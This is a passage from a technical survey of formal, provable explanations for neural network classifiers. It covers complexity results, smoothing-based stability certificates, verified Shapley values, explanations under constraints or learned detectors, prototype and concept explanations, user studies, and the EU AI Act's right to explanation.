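Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for any δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. The NP part comes from searching through the sets, and the PP part from checking each one, which amounts to counting how many inputs leave the decision unchanged. The result holds for logical circuits, and ReLU networks can represent any such circuit.

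Much of the difficulty of counting comes from borderline cases, where the probability is almost exactly δ. If a wrong answer is acceptable whenever the probability lies between δ − γ and δ, sampling is enough. For γ = 0.05, 879 random inputs give the right answer about a set outside that range with probability at least 2/3, and more samples raise that probability.

The search stays hard even with this allowance. Returning all d features is always a valid answer, and it is at most d times as large as the smallest one. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α above 0. In the worst case, a fast algorithm's guarantee is therefore little better than that of returning every feature.

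Simpler models help only a little. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that the decision problem drops from NP^PP to NP for decision trees. But according to *Unifying Formal Explanations*, finding even a minimal set, rather than a smallest one, is NP-hard for a decision tree with independent features.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* also finds that the problem is much easier for global explanations. Its global version averages the probability above over all inputs x, so it measures how often two random inputs that agree on S get the same decision. This average is monotone. If we group the inputs by their values on S and a share p of a group is approved, two random members of that group get the same decision with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the group into smaller ones, and since this function is convex, the average over the smaller groups can't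 be lower. For the example network, fixing x₃ raises the global figure from 0.751 to 0.782, although it lowers the local one at (1, 1, 0.97).

Greedy deletion therefore produces a minimal global set, and it takes polynomial time for any network that runs in polynomial time, if the distribution is a finite dataset. For local sets the same task is NP-hard. The gap is wider when the goal is the smallest set. If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm finds a global contrastive set within a factor of the smallest that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, but no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor for local sets unless P = NP. These results help a developer who wants to know which features the network generally relies on, but not the applicant, whose decision may be an exception to the average.

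### Stability under added features

Another compromise is to make a claim about all inputs in a much smaller set. In an example from *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), LIME selects patches of a photograph that are enough for an image network to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle when the rest is blank. Uncovering three more patches changes the network's answer to "coral reef".

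Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, aim to rule out such reversals. They call an explanation incrementally stable with radius r if restoring any r or fewer of the missing features leaves the class unchanged. To prove stability, they replace the classifier h with a smoothed one, f, which averages h over random masks that keep each feature with probability λ and set the others to zero.

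Smoothing limits the influence of any one feature. Restoring a feature matters only in the masks that keep it, which are a share λ of the total, and in each of those a class probability can change by at most 1. So each of f's class probabilities moves by at most λ, and the lead of the top class over the runner-up shrinks by at most 2λ per restored feature. The class is therefore safe up to the radius

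r = (lead of the top class) / 2λ

With λ = 1/4 and a lead of 0.8, the radius is 1.6, which covers one feature. Because the lead can't exceed 1, the certified radius never covers more than two features at λ = 1/4 or four at λ = 1/8. Xue and colleagues divided their images into 64 patches, and their attacks often failed to break an explanation until about half of the image had changed. This suggests that the certified radii are very conservative.

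The certificate is a proof with no sampling error. It requires only that each feature be kept with probability λ, not that features be kept independently, so Xue and colleagues use 64 coordinated masks and compute the average exactly. But the proof applies to the averaged model f, so a user who deploys h gets no guarantee. Deploying f instead takes 64 runs per prediction and lowers accuracy, because h then receives mostly blank inputs. The loss was largest for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and milder for two transformers. Xue and colleagues call the drawback small, but the 2025 paper, which shares two authors with theirs, calls the trade-off severe.

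Jin and colleagues drop the requirement that every addition preserve the class. Their stability rate is the probability that restoring a random set of at most r features preserves the class, with all such sets equally likely. One can estimate it by running the original model, without smoothing. With 738 runs, the estimate is within 0.05 of the true rate with 95% confidence, however many features there are. As with an anchor, if 59 runs all preserve the class, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the additions change it. A few additions may still change the class, although Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying "hard" stability.

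The choice of distribution matters here too. They divided each image into 196 patches and kept the top 49, leaving 147 to restore. There are far more ways to add two patches than one, so at r = 2 almost 99% of the random sets add exactly two. At r = 100 the typical set adds about 74, because most of the possible combinations are near that size, so the reported rate is little evidence of what happens when 100 are added.

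On image models, LIME and SHAP explanations had higher stability rates than gradient-based ones, and all of them beat random selections. On a language model, the methods were hard to tell apart. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often made explanations more stable with little loss of accuracy. Here too, the guarantee applies to the smoothed model.

Every version of stability is much weaker than sufficiency. Stability considers only inputs in which restored features take their actual values and missing features are zero. For the approval of (1, 1, 0), the explanation {x₁} is stable at every radius because debt is zero in all of these inputs. The definition also compares the masked inputs only with each other. An explanation can therefore be stable within a small radius even if the masked image gets a different class from the original photograph, so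 users need to check separately that the classes match.

### Scores with proofs attached

Verifiers can also be used to score features. Verified perturbation analysis (EVA) scores each feature by how much holding it fixed improves the worst case in a region. For (1, 1, 0) and the whole cube, the lowest value of g is −1.5. Holding any one of the three features fixed raises it to −0.5, so each feature scores 1. If features can change by at most 0.9, the scores are (0.8, 0.8, 0), because debt can no longer reach the veto. These scores account for every input in the region and apply to the original network. For larger networks, though, a verifier gives bounds on the worst cases instead of exact values. The difference between two such bounds isn't necessarily a bound on the true difference, so the score is an estimate even though the bounds are proven.

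Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, avoid this problem for Shapley values and compute an interval that is guaranteed to contain the exact score. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, starts with all the subsets of the other features in one group and uses a verifier to bound what feature i can add to any of them. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits the group into the subsets that contain some feature j and those that don't. A group in which s features have been decided, r of them as present, has the total Shapley weight

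1 / [ (s + 1) · C(s, r) ]

and the weighted bounds of all the groups add up to bounds on the score.

For x₁ in the example, with the baseline (0, 0, 0), the contribution in the first group is between 0 and 1, which proves only that the score lies in that range. Splitting on x₂ gives two groups, each with weight 1/2. The contribution is 0 when x₂ is present and 1 when it is absent, so the score is exactly 0.5. The algorithm never has to split on x₃, because x₃ doesn't change either contribution. On a network with many features, stopping early like this can avoid evaluating a very large number of subsets.

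In one test, Boetius and colleagues explained a convolutional digit network on an 8 × 8 grid of patches. The grid has more than 10¹⁹ subsets of patches, but VeriSHAP found the exact scores in 34 seconds because the verifier could establish that the output was constant across large groups of subsets. On tabular data, with a background of 100 inputs and a limit of ten minutes, it found exact scores for up to 25 features. For one dataset with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to bound every score to within 10% of the network's output, but it couldn't narrow this to 1% in the time allowed. On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it didn't obtain tight bounds at all. For up to 20 features, trying every subset was faster than VeriSHAP.

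The running time also depends on the network's activation function. Exact scores for a mushroom dataset took 25 seconds with ReLUs and 670 seconds with tanh, a smooth alternative. A single run of Kernel SHAP is much quicker than either, but it doesn't come with a measure of its error. Boetius and colleagues repeated it 100 times at the largest sample size their hardware could hold, which took 346 seconds on the mushroom data, and it was still less accurate than VeriSHAP. They suggest using exact scores to check the accuracy of estimators, and they did this on larger problems to confirm that Leverage SHAP is more accurate than Kernel SHAP.

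VeriSHAP's guarantee applies to the original network and covers all subsets, but only for the given background data. It also doesn't make the scores more informative about other inputs, since the exact scores are still the same for the network with the veto and the one with the mild penalty.

### Networks that name their own sufficient set

In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues train a classifier to produce a sufficient set itself, instead of searching for one after training. The classifier has a second output with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. During training, the network processes each input twice, the second time with the features outside the explanation altered. The training objective penalises any change in the prediction between the two passes, as well as wrong predictions and large explanations.

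The program can replace the other features with fixed values, draw them at random, or search for the small changes that do the most damage. The table shows results for image networks trained with the third method, where pixels could change by up to 0.12.

| Images | Size of explanation | Explanations that held | Change in accuracy | Anchors on ordinary networks: size, held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
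| handwritten digits | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% | 9.0%, 97.5% |
| small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% | 20.9%, 86.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% | 20.3%, 88.9% |

Producing an explanation takes less than a thousandth of a second, compared with about two minutes for an anchor on ImageNet. Training takes at least twice as much computation as usual. Explanations were longer for text. On film reviews, they contained 29% of the words, and 98% of the predictions stayed the same when the other words were masked. The loss of accuracy was below 1%.

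None of these explanations comes with a proof. "Held" means that a search for damaging changes did not overturn the prediction, and a better search might have. Nearly all the anchors in the table held for digits, but for another digit network, a verifier could prove only a quarter of the anchors sufficient. The percentages are also averages over test images, so they guarantee nothing about any single image. And the explanations describe the retrained network, so they cannot explain a model already in service.

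Restricting the architecture can make proofs feasible. Additive networks allow this but exclude interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* adds terms that depend on several features at once, and proves that finding a smallest sufficient set is then as hard as for general networks, even if the number of features per term is capped. However, if the interacting features form small separate groups, the number of verification rounds grows only linearly with the size of the model. For German credit data and changes of up to 0.1, the smallest proven explanations averaged 31% of the features and took about 3.6 minutes. On the same network, the deletion algorithm left 55% to 66% of the features, depending on the feature order, and took 27 to 51 minutes. The proof is complete within that range of changes and applies to the network actually in use, but the developer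 has to choose the architecture before training.

### Proofs about a dataset

One can also avoid using a verifier by restricting the region to a finite list of inputs. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, call a set of features sufficient relative to a dataset if every row that agrees with x on those features has the same decision as x. This guarantee holds without exception within the dataset, and proving it requires only the rows and their decisions, so a bank wouldn't have to reveal its network.

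The algorithm compares x with each row that has a different decision and lists the features in which they differ. An explanation must include at least one feature from every list. Suppose the dataset is the eight inputs in the first table of the example network, three of which are refused. The refused input (0, 0, 0) differs from (1, 1, 0) in x₁ and x₂, and the other two refused inputs differ from (1, 1, 0) only in x₃. The minimal explanations are therefore {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}, the same as for the whole cube.

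Without the two high-debt refusals, the explanations would be {x₁} and {x₂}, and one new applicant with a debt of 1 would refute both. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore call such explanations optimistic. As the dataset grows, an explanation may need more features, but never fewer.

Finding one minimal explanation takes time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features. Finding a smallest one is NP-hard, although it took about as long in tests on 30 datasets with between 1,000 and over a million rows. These tests explained the recorded labels, not the output of a model. Listing all the contrastive explanations took more than 250 seconds for only seven datasets, but almost nine hours for the slowest. Once the program had listed them, it took at most 71 seconds to find an abductive explanation.

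Continuous features are a problem for this approach. In the tests, two values counted as equal only if they were identical. If no other applicant has exactly the same income, income alone counts as sufficient for the decision, because no other row has the same income and a different decision. Grouping incomes into ranges avoids such empty explanations, but the result then depends on the chosen boundaries.

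## Do proven explanations cover realistic inputs and help people?

Critics of abductive explanations object that the proof has to hold for inputs that could never occur, and that the explanation is often too long to be useful. The two objections are related, because ruling out impossible inputs can shorten the explanation.

### Features that depend on each other

A verifier normally treats features as independent, so it may combine any value of one feature with any value of another, even if no real input has both. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, give an example in which two yes-or-no features record whether a person is a woman and whether the person is pregnant. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one is true, and a constraint states that only women can be pregnant.

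| Woman | Pregnant | Output | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | yes |
| no | yes | 1 | no |
| yes | no | 1 | yes |
| yes | yes | 1 | yes |

Without the constraint, explaining the output 0 for a man requires both features, because a pregnant man would get the output 1. The constraint rules out pregnant men, so "not a woman" is sufficient on its own. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that is minimal under the constraints, so adding constraints never makes a longer explanation necessary.

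Constraints can also produce explanations that misrepresent the model. Suppose another classifier outputs 1 exactly when a person isn't pregnant, and ignores the person's sex. The ordinary explanation of its output for a man is "not pregnant". Under the constraint that no man is pregnant, "not a woman" is also a sufficient explanation. A reader would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses sex. Conditional Shapley values have a similar weakness, because they give credit to features the model ignores when those features are correlated with ones it uses.

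Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous and show that there can be very many of them. For example, suppose a classifier has 20 yes-or-no features but uses only the last one, and a constraint makes the last feature true exactly when at least ten of the other 19 are. If all 20 are true, any ten of the first 19 form a minimal explanation. This gives 92,378 superfluous explanations and one that contains the feature the classifier uses.

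Their remedy is to discard a sufficient set if another one covers all the same inputs and some more. "Not pregnant" covers men and most women, while "not a woman" covers only men, so only "not pregnant" is kept. In the example with 20 features, they keep only the last feature. The drawback is that checking whether a sufficient set passes this test is computationally hard. The problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, the level at which finding a minimum explanation is already hard.

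Someone also has to supply the constraints that define realistic inputs. Constraints about pregnancy are easy to write, and Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues learned simple rules for tables from data. But nobody can write down the rules that separate photographs from all other grids of pixels.

### Learning which inputs are realistic

Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, replace written constraints with a detector π, a program that outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. A set S is then sufficient for the decision f(x) if

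for every z that agrees with x on S: if π(z) = 1, then f(z) = f(x)

They imagine a decision tree that distinguishes small images of the digits 0 and 1. If the verifier may fill the free pixels with parts of a cat, the tree may change its answer, so a set of pixels that guarantees the answer for every picture of a digit can still fail the test. The detector excludes such images, but recognising every possible picture of a 0 or a 1 can be much harder than telling the two digits apart. The detector may therefore have to be a neural network even though the classifier is a simple tree.

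The detector then largely determines how hard the explanation is to compute. For a decision tree alone, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest set of changes that alters a decision. Adding a neural network as the detector makes the corresponding decision problem NP-complete. The reason is clearest in an extreme case, where the classifier gives x one class and every other input the other class. A set S is then sufficient only if the detector rejects every other input that agrees with x on S, so whether S is sufficient depends entirely on the detector.

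If the classifier is a neural network, adding the detector doesn't raise the complexity class. Amir and colleagues prove that one network can represent both the classifier and the detector, and a verifier can search that network for an input that passes the detector and gets a different decision. The verifier still has to analyse a larger network, and even networks with a few layers are hard for it to analyse.

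With a learned detector, the proof covers only the inputs that the detector accepts. If the detector accepts some unrealistic inputs, the explanation may be longer than necessary but remains valid for the realistic ones. If the detector rejects a realistic input, the verifier may miss a real counterexample.

In the example network, suppose a detector has learned from past applicants to accept debts of up to 0.97. With income at 1, the lowest score within that limit is 0.25, so {x₁} is a proven explanation for the approval of (1, 1, 0), and so is {x₂}. Neither includes debt (x₃). If the detector accepts debts of up to 0.98, the verifier finds a refusal, and the explanations are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃} again. A change of 0.01 in the highest debt considered realistic therefore determines whether the applicant's explanation mentions debt. And if someone with a debt of 0.99 applies, the bank will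 refuse them even though full income was proven to be enough.

Such errors are most likely for rare inputs, since the detector has seen few examples of them. Those are also the inputs where a proof should have been better than an anchor. Amir and colleagues accept that a real detector only approximates the intended set of inputs, and suggest studying approximations that give a partial guarantee.

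Explanations can be proven over a finite dataset instead of using a detector, but Cooper and Amgoud show that the resulting explanations may contradict one another. A program might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and that an eagle isn't one because it lays eggs. Both explanations can hold for every animal in a sample that contains no platypus, but a platypus lays eggs and feeds its young milk, so it matches both. Explanations proven over all possible inputs can't contradict each other this way, because an input that matched both would have to receive both decisions.

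### Proofs about parts of a picture

Even when a proof covers exactly the right inputs, the resulting set of pixels may be hard to read, since the explanation of a single image often contains several hundred pixels. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, 2026) argue that the pixel is the wrong unit for a human reader and move the proof to a later layer of the network.

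They work with ProtoPNet, a type of network that classifies a picture by comparing it with prototypes, which represent parts of training images. An encoder turns the picture into a grid of vectors. The network computes how similar each vector is to each prototype, keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and multiplies these values by weights to get the class scores. The next table shows a simplified example in which the network must distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins.

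| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. ProtoPNet explains a decision by showing the prototypes with the highest similarities. If it shows only one, the explanation is "royal beak, 8", which also implies that no other similarity exceeds 8. This isn't sufficient to guarantee the prediction, because another picture with the same royal beak similarity but similarities of 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch would score 137 for emperor and 115 for royal.

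Adding the second-highest similarity, "neck patch, 3", makes the explanation sufficient. The other three similarities can now be at most 3. The worst case for "royal" is an emperor beak and a black back at 3 with no yellow crests, which gives scores of 95 for royal and 81 for emperor. The neck patch counts against the decision, but it belongs in the explanation because its low value limits how strong the remaining evidence for an emperor penguin can be.

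This check needs no verifier, because the last layer is linear and the worst case puts each free similarity at one end of its range. Soria and colleagues add prototypes in order of similarity until the check succeeds. They also tried listing pairs, each made up of a grid position and a prototype. Once the distance from a vector to one prototype is known, the triangle inequality limits the vector's distance to all the others, so a few pairs can sometimes determine the decision.

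On six of seven image datasets, the average explanation needed more than ten prototypes, so ProtoPNet's usual short lists are rarely sufficient. The average was 25 prototypes for cars and 239 for birds of 200 species. Explanations built with the triangle inequality needed an average of 6.6 pairs for correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures and 671 for correctly classified birds. For misclassified birds, they contained all 98,000 possible pairs. Soria and colleagues concede that explanations with thousands of elements are too big for people.

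The proof holds for every picture that meets the stated conditions, realistic or not, and it concerns the network in use. But the labels in the table only make the example readable. A real prototype is a vector without a name, and the network may score two patches as similar even if they look different to a person. To check whether an explanation applies to another picture, a user has to run the encoder on it, after which running the rest of the network to get the decision takes very little extra work.

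### Concepts with names

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use concepts that do have names, such as "harbour" and "forest". They get each concept's vector from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. To erase a concept from a picture, they translate the classifier's internal representation into CLIP's, remove the component for that concept, translate the result back, and run the classifier's last layer on it.

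A set of concepts is sufficient if erasing any combination of the other concepts leaves the class unchanged. For one picture of a ship, the concept "harbour" was sufficient on its own. Testing every combination is impossible with a vocabulary of 300 concepts, so Canizales and colleagues erase all the other concepts at once and run the last layer once. An unchanged class proves that the set is sufficient only if the last layer is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes the original class to another.

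They tested that assumption by taking the 50 explanations that applied to the most pictures and restoring up to ten random concepts, one after another. The class stayed the same in 52.5% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the network and the group of pictures. The lowest figure was for pictures of rivers that a network had mistaken for crops, where sets that the program reports as sufficient failed nearly half the time. The explanations are therefore closer to the stability estimates described in the previous section than to proofs, although the paper calls them formal.

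Contrastive explanations depend less on monotonicity, because a single erasure that changes the class proves that erasing those concepts can do so. Canizales and colleagues show that the simplified definition of a minimal contrastive explanation is exact. However, two of their three search methods shrink a set by removing one concept at a time, and without monotonicity they can stop before the set is minimal.

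The result also depends on the concept vectors and on the translation to CLIP and back. In one check on VGG19, an image network, the measured strength of the concept "horns" fell from 0.99 to 0.44 after translation alone, with nothing erased. Erasure can also produce representations unlike those of any real picture, so the objection about unrealistic inputs applies to representations too.

Short explanations covered many pictures, and in most groups ten or fewer covered every picture. But one of the leading explanations for "ship" combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". This might reflect a strange association in the classifier or a poor concept vector. Canizales and colleagues suggest that differences in translation quality may explain some of the differences between networks. A user would have to rule out a poor translation before blaming the classifier.

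### What people do with explanations

The paper that introduced anchors compared them with LIME in a study of 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students first saw ten predictions without explanations, then predicted the classifier's output on ten new cases. They repeated the task with new cases after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. They could answer "I don't know" and were told to make a prediction only when very confident. Each student used anchors for one dataset and LIME for another.

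| Explanations seen | Income: answered | Income: correct when answered | Reoffending: answered | Reoffending: correct when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 83.1% |
| one from LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% | 98.1% |
| one anchor | 43.1% | 100% | 24.6% | 97.8% |
| two from LIME | 78.5% | 89.9% | 63.1% | 72.9% |
| two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 45.4% | 95.8% |

Anchors mainly helped people recognise when they didn't know the answer. After one explanation on the income data, students with an anchor predicted about 43% of all cases correctly and none wrongly, while students with a LIME explanation predicted about 61% correctly and 28% wrongly. Which is better depends on how harmful a wrong prediction is. On the same data, students took 13 seconds per prediction with anchors and 28.5 with LIME, and 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

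The same students also predicted how a model would answer questions about two photographs. With an anchor, 93% of the predictions they chose to make were correct for the first photograph and 99% for the second, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME. For the first photograph, students with LIME did slightly worse than they had without any explanation.

Evidence on whether heatmaps help people is mixed. Grad-CAM's maps helped untrained users compare two networks, but heatmaps were of little use in the experiment that Yeh and colleagues describe. Soria and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Colin and colleagues as a further challenge to the practical usefulness of attribution methods.

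Comparable studies of abductive explanations for neural networks are hard to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites evidence that sufficient or contrastive conditions help people predict a model's behavior better than additive scores do. Part of that evidence is the anchors study, which used unproven rules. It supports using short conditions with a clear scope, but a proven explanation may be long and its scope unclear. The anchors had at most five conditions, many of them ranges of values, whereas an ordinary abductive explanation fixes exact values and can contain hundreds of features.

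The nearest experiment on formal explanations used logic programs instead of neural networks. Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026), in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, asked people to learn rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti, for example whether a cactus grows slowly. Each plant had six attributes. Participants first saw examples with explanations derived from the program, then classified six new plants of each kind without help. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

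- The first group saw every step of the program's reasoning.
- For the second group, the explanations left out details that made no difference among the plants in the study.
- For the third group, the explanations merged values that led to the same result, such as "water or mud" for a flower's habitat.
- The fourth group saw explanations with both changes.

In an experiment by Saribatur and colleagues, merging values significantly improved participants' accuracy, and leaving out details significantly reduced the time they took to answer. Similar changes can be made to abductive explanations. Inflated explanations replace exact values with sets of values, and constraints between features let a program drop details that matter only for impossible inputs. The experiment gives some reason to expect these refinements to help users, but its rules were far simpler than an image network. Participants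 also received explanations of the whole chain of reasoning, which an abductive explanation doesn't provide.

### What European law requires

Article 86 of the European AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused loan applicant could qualify, since the Act counts systems for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. Whoever deploys the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

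The article doesn't prescribe a method or require a proof of sufficiency, a minimum precision or scores that satisfy an axiom. It covers the whole decision-making procedure, which may include a loan officer's judgment as well as the network's output. A proven explanation of the network could be part of the answer, but the bank would still have to put it in terms the applicant understands.
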